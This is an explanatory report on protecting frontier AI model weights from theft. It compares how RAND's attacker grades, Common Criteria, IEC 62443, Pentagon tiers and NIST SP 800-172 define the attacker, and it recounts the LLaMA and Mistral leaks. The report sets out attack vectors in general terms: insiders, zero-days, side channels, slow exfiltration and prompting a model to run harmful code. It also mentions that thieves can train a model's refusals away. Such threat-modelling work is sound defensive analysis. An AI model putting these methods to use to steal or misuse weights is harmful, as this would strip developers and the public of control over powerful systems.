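# Protecting Frontier AI Models from State-Level Theft: How Security Standards Define the Attacker

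## What is being protected, and why a standard must name its attacker

A frontier AI model matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. Developers such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI spend hundreds of millions of dollars building one, and the product is a set of files that a thief can copy. The attackers that security standards for those files are designed against range from ordinary criminals to governments at the top of a scale that RAND (2024), an American research institute, drew up for attacks on AI developers. At that level, a state may spend up to a billion dollars and several years on a single operation. Experts disagree about which attackers a leading developer should prepare for. The answer affects how the developer builds its data centres, whom it hires and how freely its researchers can work.

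### Model weights

Modern AI models are neural networks, which are layers of small, connected calculating units. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. In training, the developer runs huge amounts of text, images and other data through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake, so the weights come to store what the model has learned. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, report that the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

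The files are large. In October 2026 the French developer Mistral released a model with a trillion parameters (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Parameters are the numbers set during training, and nearly all of them are weights. At two bytes each, a common format, they take up about two terabytes. Sending them over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about four and a half hours. If the developer caps outgoing traffic at one megabyte per second, it takes 23 days, which gives the developer's security staff much longer to notice.

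*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) counts this bulk as one of two advantages for the defender. The other is that a language model's legitimate output is predictable, since it consists of text. The attacker benefits from the volume of ordinary use, because customers query the model so many times a day that there is always traffic in which to hide. Size offers little protection against someone with physical access to the machine, because two terabytes fit on a pocket-sized drive.

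A developer also has more than one copy to guard. RAND lists five environments that hold them:

- Training, where the weights come into being.
- Research, where staff load a finished model to test it or train it further.
- Internal use, where the developer's own employees put the model to work.
- Public service, where customers send requests over the internet.
- Partners' premises, where another organisation runs the model independently on its own machines.

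Some copies of a model's weights are harder to defend than others. Training tends to take place on tightly controlled, purpose-built clusters, according to *CloakLM* (2026), a proposal for hiding weights in a chip's memory. The copies that serve the public often run on rented chips in shared data centres across several regions, and they stay unchanged through millions of requests. The developer can't disconnect these copies from the network because customers need to reach them.

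### Why a theft cannot be undone

A company cannot revoke stolen model weights the way it can change a stolen password. Even if it trains a new model, whoever has the old one can still run it. Bengio and colleagues describe the same problem with models whose developers publish the weights on purpose. A hosting site can take the files down, which hinders casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded them keeps a working copy and can pass it on. When weights are stolen, the developer also may not know about the theft.

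In February 2023 Meta, Facebook's parent company, offered a family of language models called LLaMA to researchers whom it approved case by case. The following month somebody posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and copies spread through torrents, a form of file-sharing with no central server to shut down. LLaMA consisted of four models, the largest with 65 billion parameters, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. Meta said that some people had tried to get around the approval process, but it stood by its release strategy. Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* (2023) cited the magazine Vice as saying this was the first time a major technology firm's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public.

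Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley were less willing to call it an accident. In a US Senate letter (2023) to Meta's chief executive, they put the word "leak" in quotation marks and argued that Meta should have expected the model to spread. They also asked how many researchers had received the weights and what had been in place to stop them from sharing, though by then it was too late for the answers to affect who had the model.

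The second leak was of a Mistral model. In late January 2024 an unknown user posted a strong model of unexplained origin on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked an old Mistral model. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* adds that Mensch did not demand its removal and only suggested, in a comment under the post, that the poster consider attribution. The leaked version carried a watermark, a hidden mark of origin that can help trace a leak but cannot reverse it. It was also quantised, meaning that somebody had stored its numbers less precisely so that it would run on weaker computers. A thief can also quantise a model to shrink the file, so a stolen copy could be smaller than the two terabytes given above.

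Neither leak required a state attacker. In both cases the developer had already given the files to outsiders, and a recipient, or someone close to one, passed them on. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of theft in the stricter sense, where someone breaks in. That is weak evidence of safety, because a spy agency has no reason to publish what it steals. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that most of the top-level state attacks they knew about had never become public.

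### What a thief gains and still lacks

The most obvious gain from stealing a model is that the thief pays for the break-in instead of the training. RAND cites training cost estimates of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. A developer starting from scratch now pays hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading system.

The thief also escapes the developer's control. A developer trains its commercial model to refuse some requests, and can watch for misuse and cut off customers. A thief with the weights can train the refusals away and use the model without the developer's oversight. Bengio and colleagues add that thieves do not face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that give a company reason to deploy its models safely.

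Above all, the thief still needs computing power. RAND put the cost of running a leading model in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one), which is trivial for one person with one project. It is less trivial for a government that wants thousands of copies working around the clock, since every running copy occupies expensive chips. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the plan of how its layers fit together. RAND does not expect this to delay anyone for long, because the plan is small enough for an engineer to memorize, and a thief may be able to work it out from the weights themselves. CyberScoop judged that turning LLaMA to harmful purposes would take a fair amount of skill, and running a model many times larger takes more. An intelligence service can hire engineers with that skill, but a lone hacker probably can't.

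Stealing a model also does not give the thief the next one, or the algorithmic insights (techniques and know-how) the developer will use to build it, unless the thief steals those separately. This affects how much a theft is worth, because anyone can download fairly good models for free. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the best downloadable models lag the best closed ones by about four months. Mozilla campaigns for open models and has an interest in reporting a short lag, although it cites the research group Epoch AI for the same figure.

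If the four-month lag is accurate, a state that steals a model already on public sale gains a short lead, and a longer one if it steals the model before release. The lag is an average, though, and may be wider in particular skills, which would matter more to a state that wants a model for one purpose, such as finding software flaws. The lag therefore lowers the value of a typical theft, but it does not determine how much harm the worst theft would do.

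### One imagined theft

Suppose a group tries to steal a model from a large developer. The developer encrypts its main copy of the weights and gives very few people access to it, so the group starts with a contractor's laptop.

Outdated software gives attackers an easy way in. RAND gives the example of LastPass, a password-storage company whose breach began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer, more than two years after a fix had come out. If the contractor keeps the laptop up to date, a better-equipped group can use a zero-day, a software flaw that has no patch because the vendor and the security community do not yet know about it. Or the group can pay the contractor for help. Someone with legitimate access who steals, or helps to steal, is an insider, and the experts RAND consulted generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk.

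The group uses the laptop to collect login details and work its way into systems that only senior engineers may use. Its activity now looks like an employee's in the logs. It targets a copy of the weights that a research team made some weeks ago for an experiment and left on a server with looser rules than the main copy's. RAND warns that a thief can still take the weights through one such copy even when the developer's security is otherwise comprehensive.

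The remaining step is exfiltration, which means copying data out of an organisation's systems without permission. Two terabytes leaving in one afternoon would stand out, so the group sends the data out slowly, in pieces. When the last piece arrives, the developer's own copy is still in place, so nothing seems to be missing.

The most capable groups can also learn secrets from a machine without logging in to it. Equipment leaks information through the time its calculations take, the power it draws and the radio waves it emits. These leaks, called side channels, can expose secrets such as the key to encrypted data.

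The developer had several chances to break this chain. It could have required a second person to approve access to any copy of the weights, kept an inventory of the copies, or limited how much data could leave the research servers. Defence in depth means using several such layers so that one failure does not open the whole system. It works only if the layers fail separately. If a single administrator's account controls all of them, an attacker who captures that account defeats every layer.

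### Secure against whom

How far the group gets depends largely on who it is. An amateur with ready-made tools probably fails to break into the laptop if its software is up to date. A criminal gang may buy a stolen login and get further, but give up when the second approval stops it, because other companies are easier to rob. An intelligence service that wants this particular model has no reason to move on. It can keep zero-days in reserve and spend a year getting someone hired.

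The same is true of buildings. Fences, cameras and guards may secure a data centre against burglars but leave it open to a foreign intelligence service that can recruit one of the guards or tamper with equipment before the supplier delivers it. A claim that a building is secure is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the attacker. A standard's attacker threshold is the strongest attacker that the standard requires a system to resist.

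Many standards never name an attacker. They list measures, such as encrypting stored data, requiring a second proof of identity at login, and hiring outside testers once a year. An auditor can check each item, but passing every check doesn't show who could still get in. Other standards start from an outcome. The SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, for example, describes a project to write a standard for AI developers. The standard's goal is security "capable of withstanding operations from the most capable nation-state actors" across computer systems, buildings, staff and suppliers. This goal names the attacker but is hard to verify. If a hired team tries to break in and fails, that is only partial evidence about what a state could do with more people and more time.

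RAND describes a related split between flexible and prescriptive frameworks. General frameworks, such as the Cybersecurity Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, have moved away from fixed levels and now guide each organisation in setting its own requirements. RAND finds this reasonable where a company mainly bears its own losses. It is a problem where a theft would harm the public, because two companies can follow the same guidance in good faith and end up with very different ideas of what counts as robust. With a prescriptive framework, however, staff may work through the list and neglect a weakness specific to their own systems. RAND defined each of its levels by an attacker, then listed measures that, in experts' judgement, would stop that attacker. It offers these lists as information for security teams and does not claim that they are a complete standard.

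Several AI developers have published policies that add another kind of threshold, under which protection increases as a model becomes more capable. For example, a developer might promise to protect a model's weights against criminal gangs once the model can help a novice make a biological weapon. The ability to help the novice is the model capability threshold, and criminal gangs are the attacker threshold. If a policy is exact about which abilities trigger stronger protection but vague about which attackers that protection must stop, outsiders cannot tell what the developer has promised.

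A developer has reasons to set a low security target or leave it vague. Protection against states is expensive and slows research, and much of the benefit goes to people other than the company's shareholders. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 experts and leaders from industry, government and civil society. The priority rated most important was a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems, and the paper treats such threats as more than any single company can handle alone. The paper discloses a conflict of interest, since three of its authors work for Irregular, a firm that sells security testing to AI developers. Deterrence, however, is a job for governments and not something Irregular sells. The public commitments that Bengio and colleagues found stop well short of protection against states. Some developers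 undertake to secure their weights against crime syndicates and insiders, and others have made no public security commitment.

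## Standards that graded attackers before AI: Common Criteria, IEC 62443 and the Pentagon's six tiers

Chip makers, power companies and armed forces had to decide which attackers to defend against long before AI developers did. Their standards grade attackers by different measures, so the same intelligence service can fall within the top level of one scale and exceed that of another.

### Common Criteria: adding up points

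Common Criteria is an international scheme in which approved laboratories test security products, such as smartcards and encryption devices, and a national body certifies the results. The laboratory looks for ways to break the product and scores how much effort each one would take. The scheme's term for this effort is attack potential. Under Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), the evaluator adds up points for five factors:

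| Factor | An easy attack | A hard attack |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a week: 1 | More than six months: 19 |
| Expertise | Layman: 0 | Several kinds of expert: 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public: 0 | Closely held secrets: 11 |
| Access to the target | Unlimited: 0 | Difficult: 10 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Several custom-built tools: 9 |

An attack that totals 9 points or fewer needs only Basic attack potential. A total of 10 to 13 points requires Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 Moderate, 20 to 24 High, and 25 or more Beyond High.

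Suppose a developer keeps the key to its encrypted weights in a tamper-resistant box, and the laboratory finds a way to extract it. The attack takes one expert (6 points) about a month (4). The expert also needs a design document that the manufacturer shares only under a confidentiality agreement (3), specialised laboratory equipment (4) and access to the box, which is moderately hard to arrange (4). The total is 21, so the attack requires High potential. The box can still pass as resistant to attackers of Moderate potential, but it fails an evaluation against attackers of High potential.

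This gives each certificate a clear attacker threshold, but even the highest one is too low for a determined state. The most demanding evaluation tests against High attack potential, and no evaluation level covers Beyond High. A team of several experts working for more than six months scores 27 on time and expertise alone. The scale also gives the same time score to all efforts longer than six months, so seven months and four years both earn 19 points. Money affects the score only through the people and equipment it buys.

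A certificate provides little information about attacks above its own level. According to FMV, the Swedish defence agency that runs the country's certification scheme, evaluators typically do not recognise flaws that take very high attack potential to exploit, so they only have to report remaining flaws in the next band up. For smartcards, Schröder writes in *Examples for the Calculation of Attack Potential for Smartcards* that a laboratory has to demonstrate an attack to show that it applies. This keeps the scoring grounded in evidence, but a commercial laboratory can only demonstrate attacks it has the time and tools to carry out.

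### IEC 62443: describing the attacker in words

IEC 62443 is a family of standards for industrial control systems, the computers that run factories, power stations and water plants. It has four security levels. IEC SL 1 covers casual or accidental violations, and the other three cover deliberate attacks of increasing strength. Schneider Electric's *IEC 62443 Standard*, a manufacturer's guide, matches each level to a type of attacker:

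| Level | Means | Resources | Skills | Motivation | Typical source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC SL 1 | Unintentional | An individual | None | None, a mistake | Accident |
| IEC SL 2 | Simple | Low | General | Low | Cybercriminal, lone hacker |
| IEC SL 3 | Sophisticated | Moderate | Specific to control systems | Moderate | Hacktivist, terrorist |
| IEC SL 4 | Sophisticated | Extended | Specific to control systems | High | Nation state |

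The definition describes the attacker's resources only as "extended". Schneider Electric explains the term as multi-disciplinary teams, and PLCnext, a brand of the German automation company Phoenix Contact, describes government organisations that pursue a target regardless of cost. Neither puts a figure on those resources. Microchip's *The ISA/IEC 62443 Approach to Security* calls the definitions qualitative.

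The likely reason is that an auditor can check compliance without knowing what an attacker might spend. IEC's *Industrial communication networks* (2013), the part of the family that covers whole systems, sets out how each requirement applies at each level. For staff logins, IEC SL 3 adds a second proof of identity when someone connects from an untrusted network, and IEC SL 4 extends this to every network. According to Wypior's *IEC62443*, an engineer's guide to applying the standard, IEC SL 3 adds 30 requirements or enhancements to those for IEC SL 2. It would also be hard to choose one attacker budget that suited both a bottling plant and a nuclear power station.

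Without the figure, readers disagree about which attackers belong at which level. Schneider Electric puts cybercrime at IEC SL 2, while Wypior puts cybercriminals and professional thieves at IEC SL 3. A plant owner who wants protection from a ransomware gang could choose either level and cite a guide in support.

The measures are also only loosely matched to the attacker. Two-factor authentication on every network is sensible, but it does not stop an intelligence service that has recruited an engineer, because the engineer has both factors.

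### The Pentagon's six tiers

The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, took a different approach. Defense Science Board's *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013) grades attackers by what they can do with flaws:

- Tiers I and II use flaws that are already public. Tier I attackers run code that other people wrote, and Tier II attackers can write their own.
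- Tiers III and IV find new flaws, the zero-days of the previous section. Tier IV attackers work in larger, well-organised teams, which may be criminal or state-run.
- Tiers V and VI create flaws in systems that are otherwise well protected. A Tier V state can tamper with hardware or software during design, manufacture or delivery. A Tier VI state can add bribery, blackmail and close physical access, and can run many such operations at once.

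The board put the cost of the top two tiers at billions of dollars, spent over years, and thought only a few countries could afford it, including the United States, China and Russia. At the low end, attack kits sold for between $40 and $4,000. The board's figure for each tier is the investment needed to operate at that level, most of which a state makes before it picks a target. The figures in RAND's later scale are for a single operation, so its billion dollars isn't comparable to the board's billions.

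Attackers can use known flaws, find new ones or create them, and each calls for a different defence. Installing updates promptly removes known flaws but not those that only the attacker knows, although good design can limit how far an attacker gets with them. A created flaw is worse, because the attacker may have altered even a well-designed system before the defender received it.

The board's example was Project GUNMAN. Between 1976 and 1984, the US embassy in Moscow and the US mission in Leningrad received sixteen IBM typewriters in which a metal bar had been replaced. The new bar looked like the original but transmitted nearly every keystroke to a nearby Soviet listening post. The United States learned of the operation only through a tip from another country's intelligence service. Even then, about 25 National Security Agency engineers had to work six days a week, using X-rays, to find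 the change. At first they could not agree whether the Soviets or IBM had made it. The board warned that somebody could hide a similar change in a modern chip, which contains billions of transistors and is far harder to inspect.

Its conclusions about defence were blunt:

- Good defences can stop Tiers I and II.
- Fixing known flaws is not enough against Tiers III and IV, so the military also needs plans for limiting the damage.
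- Nobody can fully defend against Tiers V and VI, so the country must also deter those states from attacking.

The Pentagon was some way from even the first of these. Its own test teams regularly broke into its networks with tools that anyone could download. The board considered it neither feasible nor affordable to protect every military system against the top tiers. It recommended instead isolating a small part of the force, for example 20 aircraft out of a fleet of hundreds, and protecting that part to the highest standard. It expected this, together with securing the nuclear deterrent, to cost more than $500 million a year. The Defense Science Board's later report, *Task Force on Cyber Deterrence*, found that the threat to critical infrastructure was still growing faster than efforts to reduce the infrastructure's weaknesses.

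The advice to isolate a small core applies well to model weights, which are a small part of what an AI company owns. The board's advice on limiting damage was meant to keep aircraft and radios working during an attack. It applies poorly to weights, because a developer can't undo their theft the way a military can repair a radio network after an attack.

### NIST SP 800-172: measures without a promise

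The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) designed SP 800-172 specifically to protect against strong attackers. It covers sensitive but unclassified government information that contractors hold on their own systems. The current edition replaced the 2021 original in May 2026 and is called Revision 3 only to match the numbering of a companion standard. NIST says it expands the requirements on access, network separation and supply chains. An AI developer would normally have to meet these requirements only if a federal agency wrote them into a contract.

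The attacker in SP 800-172 is the "advanced persistent threat". The final draft, *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2025), defines this as an adversary that has the expertise and resources to create its own opportunities by cyber, physical and deceptive means, returns repeatedly over a long period, and adapts to the defender's efforts. The law firm Wiley notes in *Contractors Should Prepare as NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements* that the term generally refers to groups linked to states such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The definition doesn't grade attackers or specify a budget, so it covers both a small team on a government salary and the full effort of a major intelligence service.

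SP 800-172 lists measures and does not promise an outcome. Several of the measures would suit a developer guarding weights:

- Two people must approve sensitive operations.
- Data stays only in isolated parts of the network.
- Decoy systems attract intruders and give them away.
- Staff inspect components for tampering.

The final version, *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* (Pillitteri and Ross, 2026), lets each agency choose which of these to require, based on its mission and risk assessment. The draft also contains blanks for details that NIST does not set, and the contractor must fill in any that the agency doesn't. RAND's objection that compliance with flexible frameworks can mean very different things applies here too.

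Each measure in the draft comes with a note on how it should affect the attacker, for instance by delaying an intrusion or exposing it. Ross and Pillitteri warn against assuming that any of these effects is complete, even one labelled "negate", because risk "cannot be eliminated". Meeting the standard therefore does not show that a contractor can keep a particular state out.

### What the scales leave out

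Common Criteria has the most exact scale but the narrowest scope, since it rates one way of breaking one product. A state can try many ways. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, twenty independent attempts have a 64% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't fully independent, since a defender who catches one may be ready for the next. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips and devices, also notes that evaluators do not really consider attacks made of several parts. The imagined theft in the previous section was such an attack, going from a laptop to a senior engineer's login to a research server.

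The other three cover persistence better, though none measures it. Schneider Electric's summary of IEC SL 4 mentions a campaign, NIST's definition includes persistence, and the board separates Tier VI from Tier V largely by the number of operations a state can run at once.

Common Criteria handles human spies especially badly. An attack that depends on closely held design secrets earns 11 points for knowledge, which can raise its rating from Moderate to Beyond High. If the attacker has an agent at the manufacturer, the secrets may be easy to get, and the product is then weaker than its score indicates. IEC 62443 as a whole covers staff and buildings, according to Microchip, but its definitions of the attacker do not mention recruiting anyone. NIST includes rules on staff agreements and citizenship, and it requires two approvals, so one recruited employee is not enough. The board included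 spies in its definition of Tier VI.

Physical entry is less neglected. Smartcard evaluators assume the attacker may be holding the card, so Common Criteria deals with physical attacks on a device in some detail. It scores the work of getting into a guarded building to reach the device only roughly, under the heading of access. NIST calls for alarms, surveillance and control over equipment entering and leaving a site. Tier VI again includes close access, but the board did not estimate what such an entry would cost.

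The capabilities a state already has are the hardest to grade, and the smartcard version of Common Criteria comes closest to dealing with them. Under the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020), evaluators score the work of discovering an attack separately from the work of carrying it out, because the second can become much easier once somebody publishes a script. They then add the two scores. The sum is right for a thief starting from nothing, but if an agency found the flaw three years ago and kept it, only the second score measures the work it still has to do.

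The same problem affects any scale based on an operation's budget. An agency that has already paid for its zero-days, agents and listening equipment can mount a cheap operation that looks like a much weaker attacker's. The board observed that states prefer to use the simplest method that succeeds and to hide among ordinary criminals.

However, a state that uses a stored capability risks losing it. One of the effects Ross and Pillitteri list is forcing an attacker to reveal techniques it was saving for a more valuable target. Once a defender has seen a zero-day, the vendor can fix it, and the state loses the use of it against every target. This risk gives ordinary companies some protection, because they are rarely worth the loss, but it protects a frontier developer much less, since its weights may be the target the state was saving the technique for.

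## RAND's scale of attackers, up to a billion-dollar operation

Much of the vocabulary specialists use for attacks on AI developers comes from RAND's 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*. In it, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues sort attacking operations into five grades of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and pair each with a level of protection, SL1 to SL5, that should stop it. Others have since adopted the terms. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a design for the highest level of protection, credits the term SL5 to the report. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up on the theft of know-how, reprints the five OC definitions unchanged.

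### The five grades

RAND's scale grades operations, unlike the Pentagon's tiers, which grade attackers. So the same intelligence agency can run an OC4 operation against one company and an OC5 operation against another, depending on how much it wants what each has.

| Grade | Typical source | People | Time | Budget | What the attacker starts with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist hackers | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing |
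| OC2 | Individual professional hackers | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure; insiders have fewer resources but already have access |
| OC4 | Leading state-backed groups, many foreign intelligence agencies | 100, including hackers, spies and specialists in physical entry | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, the ability to intercept communications |
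| OC5 | The top priorities of the most capable states | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades, plus the state resources of OC4 |

The sources in the second column are only examples. If an attacker's name and its resources point to different grades, its grade depends on its resources. The most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but run only a handful at OC5.

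The last column matters because RAND's definitions include the capabilities an attacker already had. A cheap operation by a well-equipped agency can therefore still belong in OC4 or OC5.

OC3 includes both a crime syndicate with ten professionals but no access and a disgruntled senior researcher who has few resources but can already reach sensitive systems. Nevo and colleagues group them because defending robustly against either takes a similar investment, although the measures only partly overlap.

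### Thirty-eight ways to get closer to the weights

An attack vector is a method that brings an attacker closer to the weights. The report lists 38 of them in nine categories:

| Category | Vectors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Using a zero-day |
| Misusing real logins | 4 | Tricking an employee into giving up a password |
| Undermining the access system | 4 | Planting a flaw in an encryption product |
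| Going around the main defences | 3 | Finding a less protected copy |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Prompting a model to run harmful code |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Infecting a USB stick that staff carry into an isolated network |
| Physical access | 7 | Posing as a cleaner |
| Supply chain | 3 | Tampering with software the developer relies on |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee |

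RAND's researchers included an attack vector if they found evidence of its successful use in a real attack, if most of the experts who commented on it considered it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for real cases that are not public. The last rule adds some methods that only a few states use, but outsiders cannot check the experts' testimony.

RAND interviewed 32 experts:

- 8 senior information security staff at frontier AI companies
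- 6 other senior staff at frontier AI companies
- 6 government national security staff who specialise in information security
- 6 prominent experts from the information security industry
- 4 independent AI experts who had worked at frontier AI organisations
- 2 specialists in insider threats

The experts scored, from 1 to 5, how feasible each vector was for each grade of attacker. RAND then showed them tentative scores, collected objections, and held in-person workshops to debate the results. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to focus on the scores they thought were wrong. Some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. RAND therefore calls the published scores a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion rather than a mathematical average. It set aside an expert's view only where known cases contradicted it, for example if the expert called an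 attack infeasible for a group that had already carried it out several times.

This is a sensible way to collect judgements about a secretive subject, but the top of the scale may rest on the knowledge of very few people. Fourteen of the 32 worked for frontier AI companies and six worked for governments on national security, though some of the others may have done government security work earlier in their careers. Even so, probably only a few have seen a top-priority state operation from the inside, and they could not have published much of what they knew.

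### What a score means

A score of 1 represents a chance of success of up to 20%. Each further point adds 20 percentage points, so a score of 5 means more than 80%. RAND gave the experts several conditions to assume:

- The chance is for a single operation against a single target.
- The target is an average technology company with only widely available security. If the attack is about defeating a particular defence, such as a tamper-resistant chip, the company has that defence.
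- The attacker is whichever member of the grade is best at this attack.
- The attack succeeds if it directly helps the attacker to steal the weights, even if more steps remain.
- The attacker has to be willing to go through with it, given the cost and the risk.

Bribery, for example, scores 4 for OC3, which means the OC3 attacker best suited to bribery has a 60% to 80% chance of getting useful help from someone at an average technology company. The chance of stealing a model from a leading developer is probably much lower. If a theft takes three independent steps, each with an 80% chance of success, the attacker completes all three only 51% of the time. But an attacker who fails at one step can often try another route.

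Military takeover of a data centre scores only 2 for OC5, although the armed forces of a major power could easily do it. The score is low because it also depends on the attacker's willingness, and RAND points out that an armed attack would be enormously costly and would probably provoke retaliation.

The scores rise steeply from OC1 to OC5. No vector gets a 5 for OC1 or OC2, and only two do for OC3: tricking employees, and using a foothold in the network to gain further access. Nine vectors get a 5 for OC4, and 20 do for OC5.

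The step from OC4 to OC5 multiplies the maximum budget by a hundred, and it mostly improves the attacker's chances against people, buildings and isolated networks. Six vectors gain two points at this step:

- getting an agent hired
- using leverage over the organisation
- obtaining access that the organisation itself approves
- defeating electronic locks and cameras
- breaking in with armed agents
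- reaching computers on isolated networks

Finding software flaws is not on this list because OC4 operations already score 4 or 5 for it, so the scale cannot show how much better an OC5 operation might be. Still, for a developer already prepared for OC4, much of the extra work of preparing for OC5 is likely to involve hiring, guarding and visitors, which a software security team does not usually control.

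### Attacks that only states are likely to manage

Nevo and colleagues count eight vectors that are likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3, with a score of 1, but feasible for OC4 or OC5, with a higher score. Their published scores contain nine that fit this description:

| Vector | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|
| Getting an agent hired | 3 | 5 |
| Using leverage over the organisation | 3 | 5 |
| Defeating electronic locks and cameras | 3 | 5 |
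| Breaking in with armed agents | 2 | 4 |
| Reading secrets through side channels | 2 | 3 |
| Breaking into tamper-resistant hardware | 2 | 3 |
| Working out the weights from the model's answers | 2 | 3 |
| Planting a flaw in an access system | 2 | 2 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 2 |

The count may have left out military takeover, the only one of the nine that remains at 1 for OC4. The report's summary gives another figure, "about a dozen". The exact number matters less than how RAND uses the scores. In its lists of security measures, RAND generally placed each measure at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for the attack it defends against. A developer that plans only for criminals would therefore find little on its list about, say, shielding equipment that leaks radio signals.

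However, a score of 1 can mean a chance as high as 20%, and some of RAND's own examples suggest that there is no clear line between what states can do and what other attackers can do. Thieves broke into a data centre in Chicago, incapacitated the guard and took thousands of dollars' worth of servers, in the fourth break-in there in two years. Activist hackers got into hundreds of thousands of security cameras made by Verkada. Researchers have extracted decryption keys from outside a room using equipment that cost $3,000, which even an OC2 attacker could afford. The examples do not refute the scores, because none of these people was after model weights and an experiment is easier than a covert operation, but they do make it unwise to treat a score of 1 as no chance at all.

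### Where the experts disagreed

The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and about what OC1 to OC3 attackers can do. They disagreed much more about OC4 and OC5 attackers, and about attacks that involve spies, physical entry, suppliers or unusual access to networks. They were particularly divided over side channels and access to large numbers of zero-days.

The disagreement about zero-days matters a great deal to defenders, because monitoring software or a second layer of defence may still stop an attacker who has two, but an attacker with 50 can break those defences too. RAND thinks capable states are likely to have such a supply. It notes that China requires people who discover zero-days to tell the state before they tell the maker of the flawed product. The published scores for this vector are 2 for OC3, 4 for OC4 and 5 for OC5. If the sceptics are right and a routine state operation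 has only a few zero-days, a developer could stop many OC4 operations with fairly modest defences.

Many people consider it infeasible to leak a whole model through a side channel, because the channel is slow and the file is huge, but an encryption key is a much smaller target.

Most experts agreed that nobody knew how feasible AI-specific attacks were. Opinions on working out a model's weights from its answers ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible. The published score for OC5 is 3, a moderate chance, but that could mean either that all the experts expected about even odds or that half thought the attack was easy and half thought it couldn't be done.

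RAND's later work looked at the theft of algorithmic insights rather than weights, so it does not settle these disputes. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts around a workshop in May 2025 and listed 44 attack vectors. Each expert answered yes or no on whether an attack was feasible, and the researchers converted the combined answers to a five-point scale. They report that human intelligence threats rated as highly feasible even for OC1, whereas all five human intelligence vectors scored 1 at that level in 2024. The change probably has more to do with the target than with the attackers, since an employee can reveal an idea in conversation but not two terabytes of weights.

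### What a billion dollars buys

Salaries could use up most of the billion-dollar OC5 budget. If each team member costs $300,000 a year, including office space and equipment, a thousand specialists working on a single target for three years would cost $900 million. That leaves $100 million for everything else. RAND cites market prices of $10,000 to $2.5 million for a single zero-day, so buying 40 at the top price would leave nothing for bribes or front companies.

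At the same cost per person, employing OC4's hundred people for one year would cost $30 million, three times the OC4 limit. The budget would be enough if each person cost no more than $100,000, or if the agency paid salaries from another account. RAND doesn't specify which applies. The amounts are best read as orders of magnitude, and a state with lower wages could field the same OC5 team for much less than $1 billion.

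In 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, a 2024 interview, the lead author estimated that stealing the weights saves at least hundreds of millions of dollars, and probably a lot more once talent and infrastructure are included. A billion-dollar theft could therefore cost more than training a similar model, and a state with plenty of chips and engineers might do better to train its own. Spending at the OC5 level makes more sense for a state that cannot get enough of either, or that urgently wants an ability only one developer's model has.

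An OC4 operation is much easier to justify because, at $10 million an attempt, a state could fail nine times out of ten and still spend less than training the model would cost.

### Why the number of attempts matters

Suppose a developer's security limits an OC4 operation to a 5% chance of stealing the weights. As with the product attacks in the previous section, 20 independent attempts would have about a 64% chance of at least one success, because the chance that all 20 fail is only about 36% (0.95 to the power of 20).

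Those 20 attempts would cost up to $200 million, a fifth of the maximum for one OC5 operation. They would be less than a fifth of the OC4 operations that a leading state can run in a year. They could also come from four states making five attempts each. If the developer cuts the chance of success per attempt to 1%, the chance that at least one of the 20 succeeds falls to 18%.

The 64% depends on the attempts being independent, which they rarely are. If the 5% is instead the chance that the developer has overlooked one particular weakness, and every attacker would find it, then all 20 attempts succeed or all 20 fail, and the overall chance of a theft stays at 5%. Real cases fall between the two figures. Catching one attempt helps the developer against the next, but an attacker who fails unnoticed learns about the defences.

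RAND's grades describe one operation at a time, though RAND acknowledges that the total chance of theft grows with the number of attempts. A promise to resist OC4 therefore doesn't rule out theft. SL4, the matching level of protection, is supposed to stop "most" OC4 operations, and a system that stopped 95 out of 100 would meet that description even if the other five stole the model.

### How far to trust the scale

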